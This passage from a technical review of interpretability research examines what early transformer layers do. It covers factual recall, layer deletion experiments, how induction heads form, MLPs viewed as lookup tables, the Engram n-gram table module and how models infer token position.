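Most of this information depends on the early MLPs. When the researchers set the MLP outputs at the name's last token to zero in ten consecutive early layers, the share of related tokens at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. But ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so the result doesn't show that the first one or two layers contribute most of the information.

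The later layers also depend on this preparation. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the highest-scoring token in at least one attention block's output at the last position. When Geva and colleagues gave these blocks an earlier version of the name's stream, the rate fell by up to 50%. The answer's average rank in the stream at the name was only about 1,000, so checking only for a likely next token there would have missed most of what the later heads could use.

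The logit lens has problems with early layers. Measuring the effect at layer 40 reduces these problems, and the experiment that blocked attention avoids them by measuring the probability of the final answer.

Other models may rely on different components. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall at the name's last token. The early layers would still prepare the information, but mainly through attention.

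In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) made the process easier to follow by using the model to describe its own activations. Their prompt listed three names, each followed by a short description, and ended with a placeholder. At a chosen layer, they replaced the placeholder's vector with the vector from the last token of another name, and the model continued with a description.

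They tried this with "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama. The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vectors at "Wales" from layers 1 and 2, and a country in Europe when given the vector from layer 3. With the layer 4 vector it described a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort, and with the layer 5 vector, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. With the layer 6 vector it described Diana herself, including her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. Over these layers, the representation at "Wales" gradually took in earlier words of the name.

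Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with 200 popular and 200 obscure subjects. The descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar. The researchers suggest that the decline may come from the method, because the placeholder's original vectors remain in the layers below the replacement. Descriptions of obscure subjects were much less accurate, as expected if the model had seen little about them in training.

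In the Diana example, the early layers have combined several words into a reference to one person. The model would still need to do this if the tokeniser kept every word whole. The example doesn't show that layer 6 already contains her biography, because the layers above the replacement still run and can add information. The vector may identify her just well enough for those layers to supply the rest.

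### How far back the early layers look

"Wales" takes in the nearest words first and then more distant ones, which suggests that early layers might specialise in nearby context. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) began a series of Google DeepMind posts on factual recall, and the fifth post tested this idea. The hypothesis was that roughly the first 10 to 20% of layers process nearby tokens, and that context from more than ten tokens back comes in later. Single tokens can be highly ambiguous, so combining them before relating them to distant text may help.

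The researchers ran arbitrary passages through a model, then cut each passage down to its last one, five or ten tokens and ran it again. At each layer they compared the two residual streams at the final token. Because all streams share a large common component, they first subtracted the average stream $\mu$:

$$\text{similarity} = \cos\left(r_{\text{full}} - \mu,\; r_{\text{cut}} - \mu\right)$$

A similarity of 1 would mean that the missing text did not change the vector's direction. As a rule of thumb, the researchers square the similarity to estimate how much information the streams share, so a similarity of 0.9 means they share about 81%.

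With five tokens left, similarity was significantly higher in early layers than in later ones. But even in early layers it was below 1, and ten tokens were not normally enough to bring it close to 1. The researchers therefore describe the early layers' specialisation as "soft". They also considered whether early streams are similar simply because the current token dominates them. If so, leaving five tokens instead of one should make little difference, but it gave a much higher similarity even after the first layer.

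Similarity fell gradually from the first layer to about layer 10 and then levelled off somewhat. If distant context came in only after the first 10 to 20% of layers, the fall should have started later. The gradual decline suggests that near and distant context both enter from the beginning, but that near context has more influence. Also cutting passages to 50 or 100 tokens would help show whether text beyond those distances enters later than text 11 tokens away.

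The hypothesis held much better for some tokens than for others. With ten tokens left, similarity after the first layer was extremely high for alphabetic tokens other than common words, including word fragments. It was lower for common words such as "of" and "the", and substantially lower for punctuation. The researchers suggest that fragments must first be combined with their neighbours, as in the repair account, whereas a comma's meaning is clear enough for longer-range processing to start at once. Commas can also summarise the sentiment of a clause, which may be longer than ten tokens, and this summary could be useful at later positions.

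Similarity also rose again in the final layer. The researchers guess that the middle layers hold long-range information for later positions as well as for the next token, and that the last layer removes what isn't needed to predict the next token. This explanation is tentative because they had expected the rise to begin several layers earlier.

### Deleting and swapping layers

If later layers depend on what early layers prepare, damaging the early layers should be especially harmful. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models on a million tokens of text. They either removed one layer, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next, or swapped two neighbouring layers.

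The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy when layers were removed or swapped. The middle layers were robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than removing one. Removing or swapping the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on one wrong token. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions.

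Lad and colleagues propose that the network works in four stages. It first combines tokens into words and names, then builds features from them, then turns these features into predictions, and finally sharpens those predictions by removing what is no longer useful. Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do, which supports the first stage. In the second stage, probes find more and more information while the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token. We would expect this if early layers prepare material for later ones, though the lens's failure in early layers is weak evidence. Lad and colleagues also stress that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

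A later version of the paper adds Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, but its main results on deletion and swapping still come from GPT-2 and Pythia. Tests of reading comprehension and general knowledge showed the same pattern as the next-token measures, with the greatest damage at the first and last layers.

The first layer could be important for reasons other than detokenisation. An earlier experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised the loss. The paper points out that ResNets, image-recognition networks with similar residual connections, also depend unusually heavily on their first layer. These networks have no tokeniser and don't predict text. Every later layer has trained on a stream that includes the first layer's output, so removing that layer may give all of them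 unfamiliar input, whatever its output represents. Lad and colleagues similarly describe the first layer as more like an extension of the embedding than a normal layer.

Deleting a layer other than the first has little effect, which is also some evidence against a strong version of the preparation account. The layers just after the first also help to recover split words and detect previous tokens, so if later layers depended heavily on any one of them, removing it should do more damage. But other layers may compensate for the missing one. An average over all tokens can also hide serious damage to a minority of them, such as the last pieces of split words, so a better test would measure the loss at those tokens separately.

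### Whether later needs created the early features

Induction and factual recall show that later layers use early features, but not that training built the features for that use. A later layer will learn to use any early feature that helps lower the loss, even one that developed for another reason.

An experiment by Bietti and colleagues shows that later parts of a network can learn from earlier parts that training hasn't improved. They left the weights that determine where the attention heads attend untrained, at their random starting values, so attention spread almost evenly over the context. The weights that turn a head's output into a prediction still learned the right associations, although the predictions were poor.

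The record of the previous token could likewise have developed because it helps immediate predictions. At "York", a preceding "New" makes "Times" or "City" more likely as the next token. At "arian", a preceding "Libert" identifies the word as "Libertarian". Once a head had formed for this purpose, an induction head in a later layer could have begun to use its output.

Defenders of the preparation account can reply that knowing the previous token often does little to help predict the next one. The word after "my cat" is likely to be much the same as the word after "the cat". Yet recording "my" at the position of "cat" lets a head in a later layer predict "cat" the next time "my" appears. For pairs like this, the record mostly helps predictions at later positions, so those predictions may provide most of the training signal for keeping it.

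This reply is more convincing about the record at one position than about the head that makes it. The head uses the same weights at every position, so if training built it to copy "New" to "York", it would also copy "my" to "cat". To show that later needs alone can create the head, an experiment has to remove the immediate benefit at every position.

Bietti and colleagues generated artificial sequences from an alphabet of 65 characters. After an ordinary character, they chose the next one according to how often it follows that character in Shakespeare. A few characters in each sequence were triggers, and each trigger was always followed by the same character, chosen at random for that sequence. A model can learn the ordinary pairs from general statistics, but it has to look back in the sequence to find a trigger's successor. Since the next character depends only on the current one and the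 rules for that sequence, the character before the current one adds practically nothing to the immediate prediction.

Two-layer transformers developed a first-layer head that attends to the previous character. They predicted the character that follows a repeated trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached only about 55%.

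To follow the process more closely, the researchers simplified the model and counted only the loss on predictions after repeated triggers. The first-layer head must record a trigger at the position just after the trigger first appears. That position usually contributes nothing to this loss, because the character there is rarely a repeated trigger. So nearly all the training signal for recording the trigger must come from later positions.

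The order of learning is also consistent with this explanation. The weights that produce the output improved first, then those that let the second-layer head find its match, and finally those that make the first-layer head attend to the previous character. Training the attention weights had no effect until the output weights had learned their associations. If the first layer learns to make the record because the second layer uses it, the first layer should receive little useful training signal until the second layer can use the record.

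The first-layer head also learned to attend to the previous character much sooner for the first 64 positions than for the rest of the 256-character sequence. Bietti and colleagues think this is because triggers usually first appear early in the sequence, and later predictions depend on those first appearances.

Learning of this kind may be slow when the context is long. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task and found that the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

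These experiments show that later predictions can create an early feature that has no immediate benefit. Later predictions may not be the main cause in models trained on real text, though, because previous tokens also help those models predict n-grams and complete split words. Olsson and colleagues' mixed keys offer some indirect evidence on this question. Deeper models improved earlier when the keys supplied information about the previous token, which suggests that ordinary models lack a usable record of that token before induction heads begin to form. Another possible explanation is that coordinating two layers simply takes longer than training one.

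The same architecture would allow a more direct test of why previous-token heads form. Mixed keys help a head find a position by its previous token, but they don't write that token into the residual stream, where the MLPs could use it for n-grams or split words. Previous-token heads should therefore be weaker in models with mixed keys if they form mainly because induction heads use them, but about as strong as in ordinary models if immediate predictions are enough to produce them.

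## Whether early MLPs are lookup tables

Many early features depend on very little text. The "school" neuron in OPT depends only on the current token, and Anthropic's "Libertarian" neuron depends only on the pieces of one word. A lookup table could do the same work by storing one vector for each token or short sequence and adding it to the residual stream whenever that token or sequence appears. A lookup requires no depth, so if early MLPs do little more than this, a model with such a table should be able to use its early layers for something else.

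Calling an MLP a lookup table can mean several things, though. It can mean that the output depends only on the current token, so that a table $T$ with one row per token could replace the block:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x_i) \approx T[t_i]$$

Calling an early MLP a lookup table can mean that its output depends only on a short n-gram, such as the last two tokens, in which case the table would need a row for each pair. It can also mean that the MLP retrieves discrete stored entries. Retrieval is a claim about how the MLP works inside, whereas dependence on a token or an n-gram concerns only its inputs and outputs. A calculator gives the same answers as a printed multiplication table without storing them.

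In Pythia, the first MLP reads only the current token's embedding, with no position vector added. One could therefore compute its output for every token in the vocabulary and replace the MLP with a table of the results without changing any prediction. The same is true of an untrained Pythia, because it follows from the architecture, so it isn't evidence that training built a table.

### Keys and values

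The idea that MLPs retrieve stored entries owes its usual form to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the block, without its bias terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\, V$$

Each row of $K$ is a key and the matching row of $V$ is its value. This is the sum over neurons from the beginning of this account in different notation, with a neuron's input pattern as the key and its output vector as the value. Geva and colleagues compare it with a neural memory, an earlier design intended for retrieval:

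$$\mathrm{MN}(x) = \sum_i p_i v_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(x \cdot k_i)}{\sum_j \exp(x \cdot k_j)}$$

Here the weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one entry leaves less for the others. If one key matches much better than the rest, the output is almost exactly that key's value, as in a lookup table. In an ordinary MLP the weights don't have to add up to one, so any number of entries can contribute at full strength.

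The formula by itself proves little. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that one can write any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system. Each training step adds to the weights the product of an error signal $e_s$ and the input $x_s$ that produced it, so after training

$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_s e_s\,(x_s \cdot x)$$

In a linear layer, the training inputs act as keys and the error signals as values. If every linear layer has this key-value form, evidence that early MLPs are lookup tables has to come from what the keys respond to and how many are active at once.

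Geva and colleagues examined both in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys per layer, found the 25 training passages that best matched each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, most patterns were shallow, and often the passages just ended in the same word. One key in the first layer matched passages ending in "substitutes". Shared topics, such as television shows, became more common from the tenth layer.

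To check this, the researchers deleted one token from each of the best-matching passages for 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the match more than deleting the first, but its effect was smaller in the upper layers. The early keys therefore depend heavily on the end of the text, as a token or n-gram table would. However, Heap and colleagues later found that random networks also produce features tied to single tokens, so shared last words in the first layer are not strong evidence that training stored something there.

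The values look less like table entries. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output matrix and checked whether its top token matched the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. The rate then rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for random guesses. But early values may just be in a format that the output matrix can't decode, which is also a problem for the logit lens.

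A count of active entries avoids this problem. For a typical input, between 10 and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys were active, so the output combined hundreds of values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. GPT-2's MLPs use a smoother activation function called GELU (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022), which is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every entry contributes at least slightly. An early MLP may contain something like stored patterns, but it doesn't return just one of them.

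### The first MLP of GPT-2 as a second embedding

GPT-2's first MLP runs after attention, so its output can depend on earlier tokens. Several studies nevertheless treat it as an extension of the embedding. When a later part of the network uses the identity of the token at a position, the first MLP's output is often a more useful input than the embedding itself. *Copy Suppression* (2023), an analysis of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, credits this observation to earlier work by Wang and colleagues and by Hanna and colleagues.

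*Copy Suppression* therefore defines a token's "effective embedding" as what its embedding becomes after passing through the first MLP with attention switched off. To justify the definition, the researchers ran the full model on 3,000 web documents and deleted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Everything that later layers use from the embedding is evidently available in what the first layer adds to the residual stream.

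A possible reason is that GPT-2's original embedding, if left in the residual stream, makes the model more likely to predict the current token again, so a re-coded version may work better. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) removed GPT-2 Small's MLPs one at a time and also found that the first was highly important for continuing sequences of digits, number words and months. It likewise suggests that this MLP acts as a "further embedding".

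These results show that the first MLP passes on the identity of the current token, but not that its output depends only on that token. The effective embedding doesn't vary with context because the researchers switched attention off to compute it. In the deletion experiment, attention was working normally, so the MLP's output could still have depended on context. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in this layer, which is evidence that some of the output does vary with the surrounding text.

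The obvious test is to replace the first MLP's output at every position with a stored vector for the current token and measure how much the loss rises. A second table, indexed by the last two tokens, would show how much of the remaining loss depends on the previous token. There seems to be no published result of this kind for GPT-2.

Even if a table could replace the block, the block can't be storing a separate row for each token. GPT-2 Small has 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so a full table would contain about 39 million numbers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, that gives 3,072 key-value pairs and about 4.7 million weights. There is only one pair for about every 16 tokens, so the block must build its outputs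 from parts that many tokens share.

### What smooth scaling can and cannot rule out

Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete retrieval because recovery of a split word improved smoothly as they strengthened the output of the MLP in Llama 2's second layer.

But they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. Suppose that the block really had looked up a stored vector $v$ for "poor". Let $h$ be the rest of the residual stream and $w$ the vector for the unsplit word. If the researchers multiply $v$ by a factor $\alpha$, the similarity just after the block is

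$$\cos(h + \alpha v,\; w) = \frac{(h + \alpha v) \cdot w}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}$$

This changes smoothly with $\alpha$ wherever $v$ came from. It can also rise and then fall, as in the experiment, because a large enough $\alpha$ makes $v$ outweigh everything else in the stream. Later layers complicate the curve but give no reason to expect a step. A more informative experiment would change the MLP's input gradually from the pieces of one word to those of another and test whether the output jumps.

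Even then, a smooth response wouldn't exclude a table whose entries are superposed in one set of weights. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) discusses an example from the two-layer model of Bietti and colleagues, where a single matrix replaces an MLP:

$$W_F = \sum_{v}\sum_{u} \log \pi_b(u \mid v)\; w_U(u)\, w_E(v)^\top$$

Here $\pi_b(u \mid v)$ is the probability that token $u$ follows token $v$, and $w_E$ and $w_U$ are the input and output vectors. Because the input vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, multiplying by $w_E(v)$ cancels almost every term except those for $v$. The result is the complete list of bigram log-probabilities for $v$. The matrix works as a lookup table, but it is linear and has no parts that switch on or off, so an input halfway between two tokens gives an output halfway between their rows.

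A stronger objection to retrieval is that Llama 2 recovers "poor" from "po" followed by "or", a sequence that training presumably gave it no reason to store. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model can also match some misspelled words to the correct one. A table indexed by exact token sequences could do neither. If the model does use stored entries, their keys must be loose enough to match sequences it has never seen.

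### Engram: a model with a real table

In January 2026, Cheng, Tian and colleagues at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek added a lookup table to language models in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They observed that much text consists of fixed local patterns, such as names and stock phrases. An ordinary transformer needs several layers to assemble a pattern such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". Their module, Engram, looks up these patterns in the table instead.

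Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000. At each position it then takes the last two tokens and the last three. A table with a row for every possible three-token sequence would need about $10^{15}$ rows, so Engram uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns any sequence $g$ into a row number:

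$$z_{i,n,k} = \varphi_{n,k}(g_{i,n}), \qquad e_i = \big[\,E_{n,k}[z_{i,n,k}]\,\big]_{n,k}$$

Here $n$ is the sequence length and $k$ indexes the hash functions, each of which has its own table $E_{n,k}$. Unrelated sequences sometimes hash to the same row, but Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, so two sequences that collide in one table rarely collide in all eight. Engram joins the retrieved rows into one vector $e_i$.

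That vector is the same whenever the same tokens appear, so Engram adds a gate that depends on context:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_i) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_i)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \alpha_i\, W_V e_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the residual stream, $d$ is its width, and $\sigma$ keeps the gate between 0 and 1. The gate can drop toward 0 when a collision or an ambiguous phrase makes the retrieved vector a poor fit for the context. A short convolution then mixes the results from nearby positions, though removing it made little difference. The module adds its output to the stream before the layer's attention block runs. Training adjusts the table rows along with the other weights.

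Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. The baseline had 72 experts per layer. For the Engram version, they removed 17 experts per layer and used the freed parameters for tables at layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token, and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

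The Engram model had a slightly lower validation loss, 1.622 against 1.634. It scored 60.4 against 57.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 55.9 against 50.9 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Gains on factual quizzes were smaller, with 50.7 against 48.8 on TriviaQA and 19.4 against 19.2 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. In separate experiments with a fixed parameter budget, the loss was lowest when the tables made up 20 to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. With larger tables, the loss rose again because too few experts were left.

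To find the best position for the table, Cheng and colleagues used a smaller 12-layer model. Its validation loss was 1.808 without Engram and 1.770 with one module at layer 2 (counting from one), the best single position. Layer 1 and deeper layers did worse. The researchers explain this as a compromise, because the table should come early enough to save the network some work, but the gate needs at least one round of attention to get information about the context. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 reduced the loss slightly further, to 1.768. The positions were compared at equal model size, but the model without Engram had 1.6 billion fewer parameters.

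### Whether the table relieves the early layers

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram relieves the early layers of reconstructing static patterns and so makes the network effectively deeper. They applied the logit lens and found that the early layers of the Engram models were closer to the final prediction than those of the baseline. They also compared layers between models using centred kernel alignment:

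$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

The matrices $K$ and $L$ record how similar each pair of inputs is in the two layers, and HSIC measures how strongly the two sets of similarities vary together. For each Engram layer, the researchers took the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their layer numbers, weighted by similarity. Layer 5 of the Engram model roughly matched layer 12 of the baseline.

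Both measures are indirect. A table of two- and three-token sequences is well suited to storing what usually comes next. If it writes such predictions into the stream, the logit lens will show faster progress even though the early layers do the same work as before. The layer comparison used the last tokens of names, where the table can add the most information. Layer 5 may resemble a deeper layer there because the table has already supplied information about the name. Neither result shows that the early layers have stopped assembling words or started doing something more useful. A more direct test would be to check whether neurons for split words disappear, or whether patching early attention has less effect on them.

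Tests on long texts give better evidence that Engram frees attention from dealing with nearby tokens. Cheng and colleagues took an Engram model and the baseline at the same loss and trained both further on 32,000-token sequences. On a task that requires finding several facts hidden in a long text, the Engram model then scored 97.0 and the baseline 84.2. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to this change in attention. This is plausible, because a table of short sequences can't hold facts from a new document, but they didn't measure whether the attention heads had changed in this way.

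They also turned off the table in the trained model. The model kept only 29 to 44% of its performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. They acknowledge that some of the damage may have occurred because the model had never trained without its table. Still, the difference between the tasks suggests that the table's main function isn't to put words together, because a model that couldn't recognise split words or names should have trouble reading a passage. Either the other layers still do most of this recognition, or they can take it over immediately. The table seems to store many of the model's facts, whereas ordinary models don't store facts only in their first layers.

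The relief account could still be right, because a model could move facts into a table and use the freed weights for reasoning. That would fit the small gain on PopQA and the large gain on BBH. But the relief would then apply to any weights that had stored facts, not specifically to those in the early layers.

### Tables in other models

A later study did not replicate the placement results. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an Alibaba model, released in August 2026, whose n-gram tables have 51 billion parameters. The team used the same kind of hashing and gating as Engram and tried a single table of fixed size at different depths.

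| Position of the table | Training loss | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 45.44 |
| Layer 1 | 1.541 | 47.30 |
| Layer 2 | 1.541 | 47.94 |
| Layer 4 | 1.544 | 46.89 |
| Layer 10 | 1.544 | 46.62 |
| Layer 15 | 1.543 | 47.37 |
| Layer 25 | 1.541 | 47.40 |

A table at layer 25 reduced the loss as much as one at layer 1 or 2. It can't have done so by supplying the early layers with already assembled words, since they run before it. Earlier layers might still do less processing because the table stores certain facts, but most of the gain evidently doesn't depend on replacing early processing. The Qwen team chose layer 2 because the hardware can fetch the table rows while the first layer is running.

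In this comparison, the models with a table also had more parameters than the model without one. When the team removed experts to keep the total constant, the best table lowered the loss only from 1.202 to 1.197, and benchmark scores did not clearly improve. With a fixed number of experts, larger tables kept reducing the loss, but most benchmark scores levelled off. Merging variants of the same token did not consistently help either, although it had been one of the most important components in Engram. The benefit of a table therefore depends a good deal on the rest of the model and its training.

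In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed two released models with such tables, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the aim of compressing them. With its tables set to zero, the DeepSeek model lost 36.8 of its 52.4 points on PopQA. Its answers were still well formed but contained the wrong facts. On TriviaQA it kept about 83% of its score, compared with 29% for the original Engram model. The Qwen model lost 12.9 of its 39.6 points on PopQA. These models depend on their tables mainly for obscure facts, and can evidently still read and write without them.

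The gates support the same conclusion. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", DeepSeek's gate is 0.035 at the first word of the title and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". Over 4,000 PopQA questions, table rows that had come up more than 1,000 times in a sample of text like the training data served 32% of the two-token lookups in layer 2. Chen and colleagues estimate, from the sizes of the gate and the stored row, that these rows supplied only 3.8% of what those lookups contributed. With three- and four-token lookups included, the figures were 13% and 2.0%. The gate also tended to be smaller for common sequences in ordinary English, Chinese and code, though the link was sometimes very weak.

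If the tables mainly made the simplest next-token predictions, common pairs should matter most, because predicting them well reduces total loss the most. But the rest of the network apparently handles those pairs well enough by itself. "Pianoplayers" is a split word, so the large gates there are compatible with the repair account, but the table could equally be supplying information about the book. Chen and colleagues also mention a small Engram-style model, trained on only 82 million tokens, whose gate values were larger for common sequences. That difference shrank as training continued, much as ordinary models learn common n-grams first and then move on to other patterns.

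A table's contribution also varies with context. DeepSeek's second table, in layer 15, has a row for "a good". Measured by the sum of its squared values, the gate was 57 times as strong in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". For a typical row in that layer, strong gates were about four times as strong as weak ones. In layer 2 the ratio was only two. The early table therefore behaves more like a fixed function of the n-gram than the later one, but its contribution still depends on context.

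Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Grafting*, trained their own models with Engram and found only small effects. The average score was 52.4 against 52.0 for the baseline at 2.8 billion parameters, and 45.0 against 45.6 at 0.9 billion. They then took the million most common sequences of each length from two to four tokens, ran a larger trained model on each sequence by itself, and filled the table instead with the model's hidden state at each sequence's last token. These frozen vectors raised the averages to 53.9 and 47.0. Storing what the larger model computes for a phrase without context therefore helps, as one would expect if much of the processing of short sequences is independent of context. Some of the benefit, though, may come from knowledge the larger model acquired in its own training.

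Some of the gain may not need stored entries. In *NGM*, Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026) took six trained models and added the average embedding of the last few tokens to the residual stream at a few layers, scaled by how well it matched what was already there. This required no further training and no new stored data. Mean scores across ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points, even though averaging the embeddings discards the order of the tokens. These gains are modest, and some of the largest were on tests where repeated runs varied by two or three points. Scores on PopQA rose by at most 0.3 points, so adding the embeddings of nearby tokens barely helped with the obscure facts that DeepSeek's tables supply.

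## Position features and what they are for

Some early MLP neurons in OPT respond to where a token is in the text and hardly at all to which token it is, unlike a lookup table, which returns the same row wherever a token sequence appears. Voita and colleagues consider these neurons a problem for the view of MLPs as key-value memories, because no pattern in the text serves as the key and the neurons' output vectors don't seem to favour any meaningful set of next tokens. If they don't, the neurons presumably lower the loss in some less direct way.

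### Where position information comes from

An attention head adds up vectors from earlier positions, and without position information the sum is the same whatever their order. GPT-2 and OPT provide this information through learned position vectors.

An informal research note from 2024, *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, examined a sparse autoencoder trained on the sum of token and position vectors in GPT-2 Small, before any layer had processed it. Only about 50 of its 24,576 features responded to position. The first few positions each had at least one feature of their own, while later positions shared features that covered a range. Position features and token features hardly overlapped, as expected when the model has only added the two vectors. These features therefore describe GPT-2's learned position vectors rather than anything its layers compute.

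Rotary encoding works inside attention instead. It splits the current position's vector, called the query, and each key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at a different speed, which gives the score

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k q_i^{(k)\top}\, \rho\big((j-i)\,g_k\big)\, k_j^{(k)}$$

Here $\rho$ is a rotation and $g_k$ is the speed of pair $k$, which ranges from 1 radian per token to about 1/10,000.

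*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) showed how a head can use the fast pairs to find the previous token. Suppose all keys are identical and the query matches them exactly at a distance of one token. A pair with speed $g$ then contributes $\cos(g(j-i+1))$ to the score between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$. At 1 radian per token, this is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. At 1/10,000 of a radian per token, it is almost 1 for all three, so a slow pair can't single out the previous token. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, two of the 16 heads rely heavily on fast pairs. One attends to the previous token and the other to the current token.

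Barbero and colleagues also trained models with two billion parameters. On Wikipedia text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 4.86 without position encoding and 4.46 with rotary encoding. Keeping only the fastest quarter of the rotations gave 4.53, most of the improvement. But removing the fastest quarter did not raise perplexity, so somewhat slower rotations can evidently serve the same purpose. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia (2025) likewise found that whether a head responds to position or to content corresponds closely to the rotation speeds it uses.

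### How the causal mask reveals position

A model with neither kind of encoding can still work out position from the causal mask, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose that a head attends equally to all the tokens it can reach, and that only the first token carries a marker, with strength 1. At position $t$, the head's output contains the marker with strength

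$$\frac{1}{t}\,(1 + 0 + \dots + 0) = \frac{1}{t}$$

The strength at position $t$ is $1/t$, so it falls from 0.5 at the second position to 0.01 at the hundredth. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\ 1/t - 0.02)$ fires only before position 50. The difference between neighbouring positions, $1/t - 1/(t+1)$, shrinks from 0.17 at the second position to 0.0001 at the hundredth, so the signal is precise only near the beginning.

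*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, with suitable weights, the first layer can recover absolute position from the mask and later layers can then compute distances between tokens. However, *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the weights have to grow rapidly to separate neighbouring positions far into a text.

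The head needs something to distinguish the tokens. If the text were a single token repeated, with no marker at the start, the average would be the same at every position. Ordinary text varies enough that the model doesn't need a marker. If the vectors $v_j$ are independent and each has variance $s^2$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} v_j\right) = \frac{s^2}{t}$$

An attention head's output tends to get smaller as the head averages more tokens. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in an untrained network with random inputs, where a probe could recover position from it. The effect persisted in the lowest layer of a trained model. Finding position in an early layer with a probe is therefore not evidence that training put it there. Averages at neighbouring positions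 are also similar because they share most of their terms. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) identifies this similarity between nearby embeddings as another source of position information.

### Models trained without position encodings

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) measured how much worse a model predicts text when the causal mask is its only source of position information. They trained models on the same text with different position encodings or none, and compared their perplexity (lower is better).

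| Position encoding | 125M parameters | 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 13.10 |
| Learned absolute | 22.04 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal (fixed absolute vectors) | 21.49 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 |

Learned absolute positions hardly helped. ALiBi, which only makes attention heads favour nearby tokens, helped more, so favouring nearby text seems to help more than knowing the exact position.

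The models without an encoding still learned position. A probe on the first layer's output did no better than chance, but it could recover some position information within four layers. By the middle of the network, it did about as well as on the model with learned position embeddings. Its predictions became less precise later in the text, as the $1/t$ calculation suggests.

To check that the mask was responsible, Haviv and colleagues also trained models that fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions. Perplexity was 147 without a position encoding and about 4 with one. In another test, they shuffled the tokens before a prediction, and the loss of the ordinary model without an encoding rose from about 4 to 11. The increase shows that the model uses word order, but not whether it uses absolute positions or distances between tokens. In small models trained on artificial tasks, *The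 Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* found that attention without an encoding most resembled attention with a relative one, which suggests that models without an encoding use distances.

### Position neurons in OPT

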